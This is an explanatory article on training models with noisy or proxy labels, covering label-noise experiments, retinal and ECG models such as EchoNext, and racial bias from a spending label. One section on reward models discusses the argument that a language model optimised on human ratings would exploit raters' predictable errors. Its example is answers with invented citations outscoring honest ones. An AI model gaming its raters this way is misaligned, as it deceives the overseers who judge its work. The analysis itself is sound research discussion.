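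In experiments, models have been more accurate than the labels they were trained on. On an artificial two-class problem, Natarajan and colleagues reached 88.5% accuracy after flipping 40% of the training labels, compared with 90.8% using clean labels. A small network that Guan and colleagues trained on MNIST had an error rate of 1.01% with correct labels and 2.29% when half the labels were wrong. With 80% wrong, the error rate rose to 8.23%.

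Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) went further in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, adding 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. The number of correct labels it needed rose slightly faster than the amount of noise. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed 10,000.

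These results do not guarantee success for every training method. The formula describes what a flexible model could learn from unlimited data. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes an earlier proof that some common methods can perform close to random guessing even when the errors are purely random.

Methods that correct for label noise can work well across a population and still make unforeseeable mistakes on individual patients. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) tested models on clinical predictions after corrupting 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels. Even a small share of incorrect labels casts doubt on many more predictions than it makes wrong, because nobody knows which labels they are.

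### A model that looks worse than its labels

Suppose a sensor's labels are wrong 15% of the time at random, and a model trained on them is right about the target 95% of the time. With two classes, the model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

The model's measured accuracy is therefore 81.5%. The model makes a third as many mistakes as the labels contain, but someone who compares this figure with the labels' 85% accuracy might conclude that the model is worse. Someone who knows the labels' error rate can recover the model's true accuracy by calculating (0.815 − 0.15)/(1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.95. This correction is valid only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the sensor's.

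Now suppose that 15% of the labels are still wrong, but that the errors follow a visible feature. Of 1,000 neurons, 500 are dead, and 150 of the dead ones still have long neurites. Those 150 are labelled live, and all the other labels are correct. Every neuron with neurites is therefore labelled live, so the model learns to classify any neuron with neurites as live. It can match every label while being right about only 850 neurons. With random errors, a perfect model would match only 85% of the labels. The worse model therefore gets the higher score, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce its mistake.

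Annotators may also misjudge images with a particular feature only some of the time. If they mislabel dead neurons with neurites 40% of the time, and something else in the images makes the death clear, the chance of a "dead" label is 0.6. A model that picks the likelier label can then be right about all of these neurons. If the annotators are wrong 60% of the time, the model will be wrong about all of them, even though the annotators got 40% right. In this respect, training on annotations works much like a majority vote.

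The ranking gets worse even when only a minority of the labels are wrong. At an error rate of 40%, a neuron that is certainly dead but has neurites gets a score of 0.6. A neuron without neurites that has a 70% chance of being dead gets 0.7 if its labels are reliable, so the model ranks it above the neuron that is certainly dead.

All of this applies to instruments too, including the calcium sensor if it does mislabel dim cells more often than bright ones.

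### Models trained on people's own labels

Annotators' errors are usually partly random and partly systematic, so only experiments can show how much more accurate than the annotators a model can become by averaging their labels.

Guan and colleagues had 126,522 training photographs for retinopathy, graded by 54 eye doctors. Most of the doctors had graded only a small share of the photographs. The baseline network learned to predict the doctors' average opinion. A second network had a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and one more for all the rest. It learned to predict each doctor's grades, and the researchers averaged these predictions. They also tried learning how much weight to give each doctor's predicted grades.

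Three retina specialists set the reference grades, discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The baseline network had an error rate of 23.83% against those grades. Averaging the simulated doctors' grades reduced it to 21.86%, and weighting them reduced it to 20.58%. The further improvement from weighting suggests that some of the error came from stable differences between doctors, which a plain average handles poorly.

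The study does not directly show that the network beat individual doctors, because it did not score any doctors against the panel. The panel also looked at the same photographs, so it would have missed any sign that all retina specialists miss.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers labelled each image. Judged by the dataset's original labels, which also came from people, a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9.03%.

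Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained models on these workers' labels for 40,000 of the images and tested them on the other 10,000. The three sets of human labels were between 81.9% and 82.8% accurate on the test images. Thirteen models, most of them trained with a method for handling noisy labels, scored between 84.5% and 89.9%. Ordinary training gave 85.0%, so simply averaging out the workers' errors was enough to beat a typical worker.

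The models overtook single annotators, but a majority vote of three annotators was still slightly more accurate than the best model. The vote was right about 91% of the time across the full set of 50,000 images.

The workers' mistakes followed the content of the pictures. Workers often confused trucks with cars and rarely confused either with animals. Random errors would probably have done less damage. If the mistakes had been unrelated and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a vote of three would have been wrong on only about 6% of the images. Wei and colleagues also collected labels for a harder, 100-class version of the dataset, with one worker labelling each image. For pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so a model trained on those labels would probably learn the wrong name.

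Liu and colleagues found that different models tended to make the same mistakes, and that these differed from people's. People were also more accurate than the models on images where the models had low confidence. A model with a higher overall score can therefore still do worse than people on some kinds of cases.

### The dispute over ratings by people

Results on noisy labels also come up in arguments about how developers train language models. In a common method, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

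Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that training on human ratings passes on the raters' mistakes. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about his claim, quotes him as saying that people make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best way to predict the ratings is to predict those errors too, and a system that pursues high ratings strongly enough would seek out the cases where raters go wrong.

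Critics of this argument point to experiments on noisy labels. In one, Rolnick and colleagues added 20 wrongly or randomly labelled digits for each correct one and made some wrong labels more common than others. The networks did about as well as with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Even errors that followed a simple, regular rule, such as "1s often get the label 7", did little harm. These critics therefore expect biased ratings to make a model somewhat worse, but not catastrophically so.

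Those who side with Yudkowsky reply that the right label remained the most common one in nearly all of these tests, and that performance fell when it did not. Raters may prefer a false answer most of the time if they share a misconception, or if they reward detailed citations without checking that the sources exist. Rolnick and colleagues also state that the errors in their experiments could depend on the class of an image but not on the image itself. This excludes errors that follow a pattern in the input, which a model could learn from human ratings.

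One participant in the dialogue also objects that a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should only do harm where it is wrong. The other answers that "bias" is a misleading word, because people's ratings are sometimes very far from what they want. He gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. People who rate the day afterwards will tend to underweight the queues, so collecting more ratings does not remove the error. He thinks a reward model can be approximate, but it has to be roughly right everywhere.

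Yudkowsky's side has the better argument about what the reward model learns. The robustness results assume that errors within a class don't depend on the input, but the workers' labels for CIFAR-10 show that real human errors do. It may not matter whether the right rating is the most common one, because the language model is trained on the reward model's scores rather than on a choice between "good" and "bad".

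Suppose raters approve of bad answers with invented citations 45% of the time. An accurate reward model gives such an answer a score of 0.45. A cautious answer to a hard question might have a 40% chance of being good, with raters randomly misjudging 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Its score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.42. The answer that is certainly bad scores higher, even though most raters would reject it.

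Whether the result would be catastrophic depends on how often people are fooled and on what happens when training pushes a model towards high scores, which the experiments on noisy labels did not test. Researchers cannot measure how often people are fooled from ratings alone, because a shared mistake looks the same as a correct consensus. They would need labels more reliable than the ratings, as in experiments on weak-to-strong training.

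## Labels from another instrument: eye photographs and heart tracings

Hospitals often examine the same person with two instruments, one cheap and one more informative. Researchers can use the cheap recording as a model's input and take the label from the other. In the neuron experiments, researchers did this with two colours of light from a single cell. A patient's two recordings may come from different departments and be months apart, but hospital archives already hold many of them, so a team can collect hundreds of thousands of labels without asking anyone to annotate an image.

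*Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays* gives a reason to label chest X-rays using heart ultrasound. Ultrasound is the main test for abnormal heart structure, but doctors usually reserve it for patients who already seem likely to have a problem, and many more people have chest X-rays. Elias and Bhave (2024) released *CheXchoNet*, a dataset of chest X-rays with labels from heart ultrasound.

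The labels can also come from a blood test. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs for Detection of Structural, Metabolic and Systemic Disease* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes a 2019 model that learned to detect dangerously high potassium from the heart's electrical activity. Its AUC ranged from 0.853 to 0.883 across hospitals.

### How much an eye photograph reveals

An early and influential example used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. The rest were volunteers in UK Biobank, a research project that had also measured their health and given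 them questionnaires.

The labels were facts already on file with the project or the clinics, including age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and body mass index (weight relative to height). Some EyePACS clinics had also recorded HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past few months. Nobody had to judge a photograph to produce these labels, though not all of them are instrument readings, since smoking status presumably came from a questionnaire.

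On 12,026 other UK Biobank patients, the AUC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for current smoking. For continuous quantities, the researchers reported the average error and R². An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving everyone the average value, and 1 means they are perfect.

| Quantity | Network's average error | Average error if everyone gets the mean | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
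| Systolic blood pressure (the higher number) | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (the lower number) | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c (999 EyePACS patients) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

The researchers used the same kind of network and much the same photographs for every quantity, so this spread suggests how much of each one is visible in the eye, which they could not have learned from annotations alone.

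A high score on new patients shows that the photograph contains at least that much information about the label, directly or through something correlated with the label. For example, blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a network that recognises age can predict some of the variation in blood pressure. A low score is harder to interpret, because the label may be at fault. If half the variation in single blood pressure readings came from passing causes, such as nerves or a rushed walk to the clinic, even someone who knew every patient's usual pressure exactly could reach an R² of only 0.5. The network's 0.36 would then be almost three quarters of the maximum possible. The smoking label has a different weakness, because someone who quit last month counts as a non-smoker. Weight and height are easy to measure accurately, so the poor result for body mass index is better evidence that the retina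 reveals little about it, although a larger dataset might uncover more.

R² also depends on which patients are tested. For age, it was higher among the EyePACS patients (0.82), even though the average error was slightly larger (3.42 years). Their ages were more spread out, so there was more variation to explain.

Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks to produce maps of the areas that influenced each prediction. Three eye doctors then examined 100 maps for each quantity without knowing what the network was predicting. Blood vessels were highlighted in 98% of the maps for systolic pressure and 95% of those for age. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted nothing specific. This fits the low score for body mass index, but diastolic pressure had a much better score with almost equally vague maps, so a vague map does not mean that the signal is missing.

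The researchers also trained a network to predict which UK Biobank patients would have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within five years. Its AUC was 0.70. Age alone gave 0.66, and a combination of age, sex, smoking, systolic pressure and body mass index gave 0.72. Adding the network's prediction to those five factors raised the AUC to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE, a European risk calculator, left its AUC unchanged at 0.72. Only 105 patients in the test had an event, so these figures are imprecise. But they suggest that an eye photograph can predict several risk factors surprisingly well and still add little to what a doctor can learn from a few questions and simple measurements.

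### Repeating the result on sex

The result on sex surprised eye doctors most. In a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then tried in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), using a Google tool that designs and trains a network automatically, so doctors can use it without writing code. They trained the network on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, about a tenth as many as Poplin and colleagues had used, and reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

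This check was only partly independent, because UK Biobank had also supplied some of the original data. The team therefore tested the network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where its accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was right about 85.4% of the eyes with a healthy fovea, the small pit that provides sharp central vision, but only 69.4% of those with disease there. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the fovea. That seems reasonable, although UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly healthy, so the network may also have done worse on diseased eyes because they differed from those it was trained on.

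For one test photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, so the scoring counted it as an error. The case shows that an administrative record can be wrong about a biological target, though a single case proves nothing about the network.

*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography and optical coherence tomography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports weaker results from photographs of a mixed group of clinic patients, with an AUC of 0.80 for sex and an average error of 6.3 years for age. Full three-dimensional scans from optical coherence tomography, which scans the layers of the retina in depth, raised the AUC for sex to 0.90 and reduced the error for age to 4.5 years. The amount of information about age and sex in an image therefore depends on the instrument and the patients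 as well as the organ.

Korot and colleagues say that retina specialists cannot readily tell sex from these photographs, though they did not test any. They acknowledge that the task has no clinical use, since clinics already know their patients' sex. Its value is in showing that a network can find a signal that specialists had not described. They predicted smoking with an AUC of 0.64, below the original 0.71.

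### Pairing heart tracings with ultrasound

Pairing two heart tests has a more obvious practical use. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It takes seconds and costs little, and doctors use it mainly to find abnormal rhythms and signs of a heart attack. An echocardiogram, or heart ultrasound, shows the valves, walls and chambers in motion, but it needs an experienced operator to take the images and a cardiologist to interpret them.

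In 2019, a team led by Zachi Attia paired the two tests to train a model to find patients whose hearts pump weakly. Doctors usually measure pumping strength by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that each beat pushes out. Shaulian and colleagues report that the model learned from more than 44,000 patients to recognise an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and had an AUC of 0.93 on more than 52,000 others.

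The model wrongly flagged some patients who had a normal ejection fraction at the time but were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later. Similarly, patients wrongly flagged by a later model for narrowing of the aortic valve developed the disease at about twice the rate of those it had correctly cleared. The models may have detected disease before the ultrasound could. Or they may have responded to age or general poor health, which also predict future heart disease. The labels are not enough to distinguish these explanations because they record the state of the heart only around a single date.

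EchoNext extended the approach to many kinds of structural heart disease, meaning disorders of the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Researchers at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian hospital published it in *Nature* in 2025. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, they trained it on more than 1.2 million ECG–ultrasound pairs from 230,000 patients, though in 2026 the hospital reported 700,000 pairs but the same number of patients. The network's inputs are the tracing, the patient's age and sex, and five standard measurements, such as heart rate. On new patients from the same hospitals, its AUC was 0.85.

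### Building one label from eleven findings

Elias and Finer (2026), in *EchoNext*, describe how the labels work in a public set of 100,000 tracings. A program extracts the results of each ultrasound from the hospital's records and converts them into eleven yes-or-no findings. Four depend on measured numbers:

- The ejection fraction is 45% or less.
- The wall of the left ventricle is at least 13 mm thick.
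- The estimated pressure in the artery to the lungs is at least 45 mmHg.
- Blood leaks back through the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart, at 3.2 metres per second or faster.

A clinician grades the other seven findings: leaks in each of the four valves, narrowing of the aortic valve, weak pumping by the right ventricle, and fluid around the heart. Each of these counts as present if its grade is moderate or worse. A patient is labeled as having structural heart disease if at least one of the eleven findings is present.

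A tracing is positive if the patient had an ultrasound showing such disease within the following year. For patients without disease, every tracing before the latest ultrasound is negative. These rules yield many more labels than same-day pairs would, but the labels are less accurate. A heart can weaken in the months between a tracing and an ultrasound, and one that was weak at the time of a tracing may have recovered before an ultrasound five years later.

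The combined label makes sense for screening because each of the eleven findings would lead to the same next step, an ultrasound. Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, report that combining conditions in an earlier model also increased the share of its alarms that were correct. But combining findings also combines their errors. If each finding were wrongly marked present in 1% of healthy patients, and these errors were unrelated, about 10% of healthy patients would have a positive label. The real figure is probably lower because some findings overlap. The pressure estimate, for example, depends largely on the speed of the tricuspid leak.

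These labels therefore depend considerably on human judgement. Clinicians assign seven of the eleven findings, and Elias and Finer note that even some of the measurements vary between observers. AJMC (2025) also warns that clinicians' interpretations may introduce an unknown bias. As with the biopsy results for mammograms, clinicians are at least interpreting data from a better instrument than the one the model uses. But the person grading the ultrasound may have seen the patient's ECG or known why a doctor ordered the scan.

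Other teams rely even more on clinicians' interpretation. sciencenews.dk's *AI may reveal hidden heart disease through a simple wrist-style ECG* describes a model from Yale that learned to match 194,551 tracings with the patients' written ultrasound reports. At the other extreme, a laboratory analyser provided the potassium model's label without any clinician grading.

Everyone in these datasets had an ultrasound, usually because a doctor suspected something, so the labels are selective.

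### The test against cardiologists

Abbaoui and colleagues, three of whom also worked on EchoNext, describe a comparison of the model with 13 cardiologists on 150 tracings from the test set. The cardiologists first saw each tracing with its standard measurements and the patient's age and sex, but without a medical history or physical examination. They then saw the same tracings with EchoNext's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and were told whether it reached the 0.6 cut-off for disease.

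| Reader | Accuracy | Diseased patients found | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |
| Cardiologists with EchoNext's score | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| EchoNext alone | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |

NewYork-Presbyterian describes this as a test on 3,200 ECG reviews, half of them with the score. These were repeated readings of the same 150 tracings. If every cardiologist had read every tracing both with and without the score, there would have been 3,900 readings, so some of them must have read fewer. EchoNext found 72.6% of the patients with disease. The hospital states that it identified 77% of structural heart problems, but that figure is its accuracy on all tracings.

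The model's percentages are consistent with a set of 62 diseased and 88 healthy patients. Calling every patient healthy would have been right 58.7% of the time on such a set, only about five points less often than the cardiologists were. With a sample of 150, chance could shift the model's accuracy by about seven points in either direction. But the model and the cardiologists read tracings from the same set, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected the cardiologists' scores too.

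The lead of 13 points is probably real, and it mainly shows that an ECG contains more information about the heart's structure than cardiologists know how to extract. It does not mean that EchoNext is better than cardiologists at diagnosing heart disease. Pierre Elias, who led the project, says that medical schools teach that structural heart disease cannot be detected from an ECG. The cardiologists were therefore attempting something they do not normally do, without their usual access to symptoms, heart sounds and earlier records. EchoNext had also learned exactly where the label separates mild from moderate disease, much as the neuron network had learned the sensor's criterion for death.

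The cardiologists could have reached 77.3% by copying the model's classification every time. After seeing its score, they closed about two fifths of the gap between their initial result and that figure, though some of the gain may have come from looking at the tracing a second time. When they overruled the model, they were evidently wrong more often than right. AJMC quotes the researchers as saying that this needs further study. The result may not carry over to a clinic, where a cardiologist who knows the patient's history would have better reasons to overrule a score.

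### Following the patients it flagged

The team then ran EchoNext for eight months on the tracings of nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound. They did not tell the patients' doctors the results, so the model could not influence care. EchoNext flagged more than 7,500 patients (9%). Within a year, 55% of those patients had their first ultrasound for other reasons, and nearly three quarters of these ultrasounds showed structural heart disease, about twice the usual rate for a first ultrasound.

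NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that doctors might have diagnosed about 2,000 more people if all the flagged patients had had an ultrasound. This assumes that disease was as common among flagged patients who did not have an ultrasound as among those who did. It was probably less common, because doctors tend to order ultrasounds for patients with worrying symptoms. Most of the patients EchoNext did not flag apparently had no ultrasound either, so the exercise cannot show how many cases EchoNext missed.

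A better test would offer an ultrasound to flagged patients whether or not their doctors suspected anything. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* mentions a small prospective pilot in which 73% of high-risk participants had unrecognised heart disease. This is close to the figure from the larger group, which makes the estimate more believable, but the pilot's small size leaves a wide margin of error.

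### A smaller version in another hospital

The researchers also released EchoNext-Mini, a smaller model trained on the public tracings. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, who had no part in developing the model, tested it on 45,878 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, 2026). They first confirmed that their copy reproduced the published results on the original test set. The AUC for structural heart disease was 0.790 on the Boston patients and 0.820 on the original test set.

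This drop is much smaller than the neuron network's drop on human motor neurons. The model did best on weak pumping by the right ventricle, with an AUC of 0.837, and worst on thickened heart walls, at 0.679. Thickened walls were also its weakest finding on the original set. Otabor and colleagues found that it recognised severe thickening better, so mild thickening may have little effect on an ECG.

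Part of the overall score comes from age, which the model receives as an input. In Boston, 31.7% of patients under 65 had structural heart disease, compared with 69.5% of those aged 80 or over. A model can therefore raise its AUC by ranking older patients above younger ones. Within each of the three age groups, the AUC was lower than the overall 0.790, falling from 0.773 in the youngest group to 0.732 in the oldest.

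The Boston records also exposed a weakness in the labelling rules. EchoNext's developers counted any unrecorded finding as absent. This was reasonable at their own hospitals, where clinicians almost always filled in the fields, and a review of 50 cases for each finding found at most one error. In Boston, clinicians graded leaks of the aortic valve in only a minority of patients. The AUC for this leak is 0.730 if ungraded patients are counted as free of it and 0.634 if they are excluded. The higher figure is probably too high because many ungraded patients are easy to classify as healthy, and the lower is probably too low because clinicians tend to grade a valve when they already suspect a problem.

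#### Scores that rank patients but overstate the risk

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. A doctor who tells a patient that the risk is 40% also needs the model to be well calibrated, meaning that about 40 in every 100 patients with that score have the disease. For structural heart disease as a whole, EchoNext-Mini's average predicted risk in Boston was 44.4%, close to the 47.2% of patients who had the disease.

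The model's scores for the eleven findings were far too high. On average, it estimated a 38.8% risk of significant fluid around the heart, when only 0.6% of patients had it. The same problem appeared on the original test set, so the move to another hospital was not the cause. The scores look like those of a network trained as if every finding were present in about half of the patients. Developers often weight rare cases more heavily during training, as the neuron researchers did with dead cells, which can have this effect.

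Otabor and colleagues corrected the scores using only how common each finding was in the training data. The method multiplies the model's odds by the odds of the finding among the training patients. Suppose 5% of training patients had a narrowed valve and the model gives a new patient an 80% risk. The model's odds are 4 to 1, and the odds in the training data are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.21 to 1, or a risk of about 17%. Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same.

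This correction largely fixed the problem without any ultrasound results from Boston, but not for every finding. On average, the corrected risk of weak pumping by the right ventricle was still about twice as high as it should have been. A hospital with its own ultrasound results can calibrate more accurately by fitting the correction to them.

Ranking alone can still help a hospital decide whom to examine first. If the Boston hospital had been able to scan only 10% of these patients, it would have found 19.1% of the cases by choosing those with the highest scores, compared with 10% by choosing at random. Finding half of the cases would have required scanning 30% of the patients instead of 50%. Otabor and colleagues acknowledge that the real improvement would be smaller, because doctors do not choose patients at random.

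### Earlier diagnosis and longer life

The ultrasound label describes a heart on a particular day, but people have heart scans so that doctors can treat disease in time to prevent disability or death. A model that predicts the scan result better than cardiologists can could still make no difference to patients. For the model to help, someone has to act on its warning, a scan has to confirm the disease, and treatment has to work better then than it would a year later.

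The EAGLE trial, published in 2021, tested the first steps of this process. It randomly assigned primary care teams either to see the results of an ECG model that detects weak hearts or to continue with usual care. The trial covered 22,641 patients without known heart failure. Within 90 days of the ECG, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the model group and 1.6% in the usual-care group. Among patients the model flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. The total number of ultrasounds hardly changed, so doctors found more cases mostly by scanning different people.

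This is good evidence that such a model can change what doctors do and lead to earlier diagnoses. Abbaoui and colleagues conclude that trials of ECG screening for a low ejection fraction have not shown improvements in "hard clinical outcomes" (events such as death). Shaulian and colleagues describe EAGLE's effect on treatment and long-term outcomes as uncertain.

An effect on survival would be hard to detect in these trials, so they do not show that screening is useless. If half of EAGLE's patients were in each group, the difference of half a percentage point amounts to about 57 extra diagnoses. If earlier treatment saved one in 20 of these people over the next few years, there would be about three fewer deaths in a group of more than 11,000, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from chance.

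The benefit probably also depends on the disease. Some evidence suggests that treating severe narrowing of the aortic valve early helps. In the EARLY-TAVR trial, patients without symptoms whose valve was replaced promptly had fewer deaths, strokes and unplanned heart-related hospital stays combined than those whom doctors monitored. Screening could find more such patients, but the trial tested only the treatment, in patients who were already diagnosed.

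Medical Economics (2026) reported in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared EchoNext to flag six types of structural heart disease. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection of Structural Heart Disease* reports that clinicians can use it free through an online service. A trial called SAGE is testing whether screening with EchoNext in emergency departments improves the detection and management of heart disease. Independent results like those from Boston are particularly valuable because Elias has founded a company to sell the technology, and the hospital has invested in it.

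One SAGE patient was a 45-year-old man who came to the emergency department short of breath after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home when he improved. EchoNext had flagged his ECG, and the ultrasound that followed showed advanced disease of the heart muscle. Six months after the diagnosis he had a successful heart transplant. The head of the hospital's transplant service says the warning helped the team act faster. That is plausible, although he was ill enough that he might soon have returned and had the same ultrasound without the warning.

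## When the measurement is not the target

EchoNext learned from ultrasound results, which are close to what cardiologists want to know. Many recorded labels are further from their target, and a good score on held-out data does not rule this out. A label may record the wrong quantity, or exist only for people someone chose to test. Even with correct and complete labels, a model may rely on a feature that happens to accompany the target in the available data.

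### Predicting spending instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

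The software took a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and produced a risk score for the following year. It did not use race as an input. Its label was the total amount spent on the patient's care in that following year.

The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

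The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, average spending in the following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the software only against spending, the label it was trained to predict, would have found almost no bias.

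The bias appeared when the researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Both results can be true because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include problems with transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

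*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the full paper with a commentary by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus say more bluntly that treatment people cannot get is, by definition, cheaper.

Suppose spending is $2,500 for each condition a white patient has and $2,000 for each condition a Black patient has. A model that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, because both will cost $10,000. More data cannot fix this because the label error is systematic.

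Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. If the software had estimated only how ill people were, the Black patients would have cost less. It must therefore have used inputs other than race, perhaps including the previous year's costs, to predict that some patients would receive less care.

Extra inputs can even make such a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, because an algorithm will ignore anything unhelpful. This holds only if the label is the target. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives an hour from the hospital and therefore receives $2,000 less care. A model without distance as an input gives them the same score, which is correct if the aim is to rank them by need. With distance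 added, the model predicts spending more accurately and ranks the more distant patient lower.

### What happened with other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They tested each on patients outside its training data and looked at the 3% with the highest predicted risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all spending in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
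|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it had learned to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others. However, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy might miss this difference and consider any of the labels acceptable.

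According to the paper's abstract, removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This more striking figure comes from a separate simulation that replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients in line from each group were equally ill.

The simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. It also added only Black patients, although there must have been some very sick white patients below the cut-off. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what changing the label could achieve in practice.

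The company that made the software repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and training method but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

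Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The size of the improvement is less surprising, because the new label included health and the researchers also judged the result by a measure of health.

Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted conditions had been chosen.

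### Learning from patients' pain

Two of the same researchers later worked on a 2021 study of knee pain in which a more subjective label reduced a bias. Black patients in the US tend to report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that radiologists do not grade. Their usual scale, which runs from 0 to 4, was developed decades ago in white British populations.

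To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. The pain score came from a questionnaire about everyday movements and ran from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. The training set had 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, and the test set had 11,320 from another 1,295. Training still used human annotations, because the network also learned, as a secondary task, to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had scored.

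In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. The researchers then calculated how much of this gap remained between patients whose knees were equally bad according to each measure.

| Gap in pain between | Explained by the radiologists' grade | Explained by the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
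| Patients with lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The standard grade must therefore leave out some pain-related signs in the X-rays. Both the network (R² = 0.16) and the grade (R² = 0.10) still leave most of the variation in pain unexplained.

The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it cannot have only been recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients, whatever the cause.

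In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained a network without data from any Black patients, so it could not learn that they reported more pain. Its score still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did.

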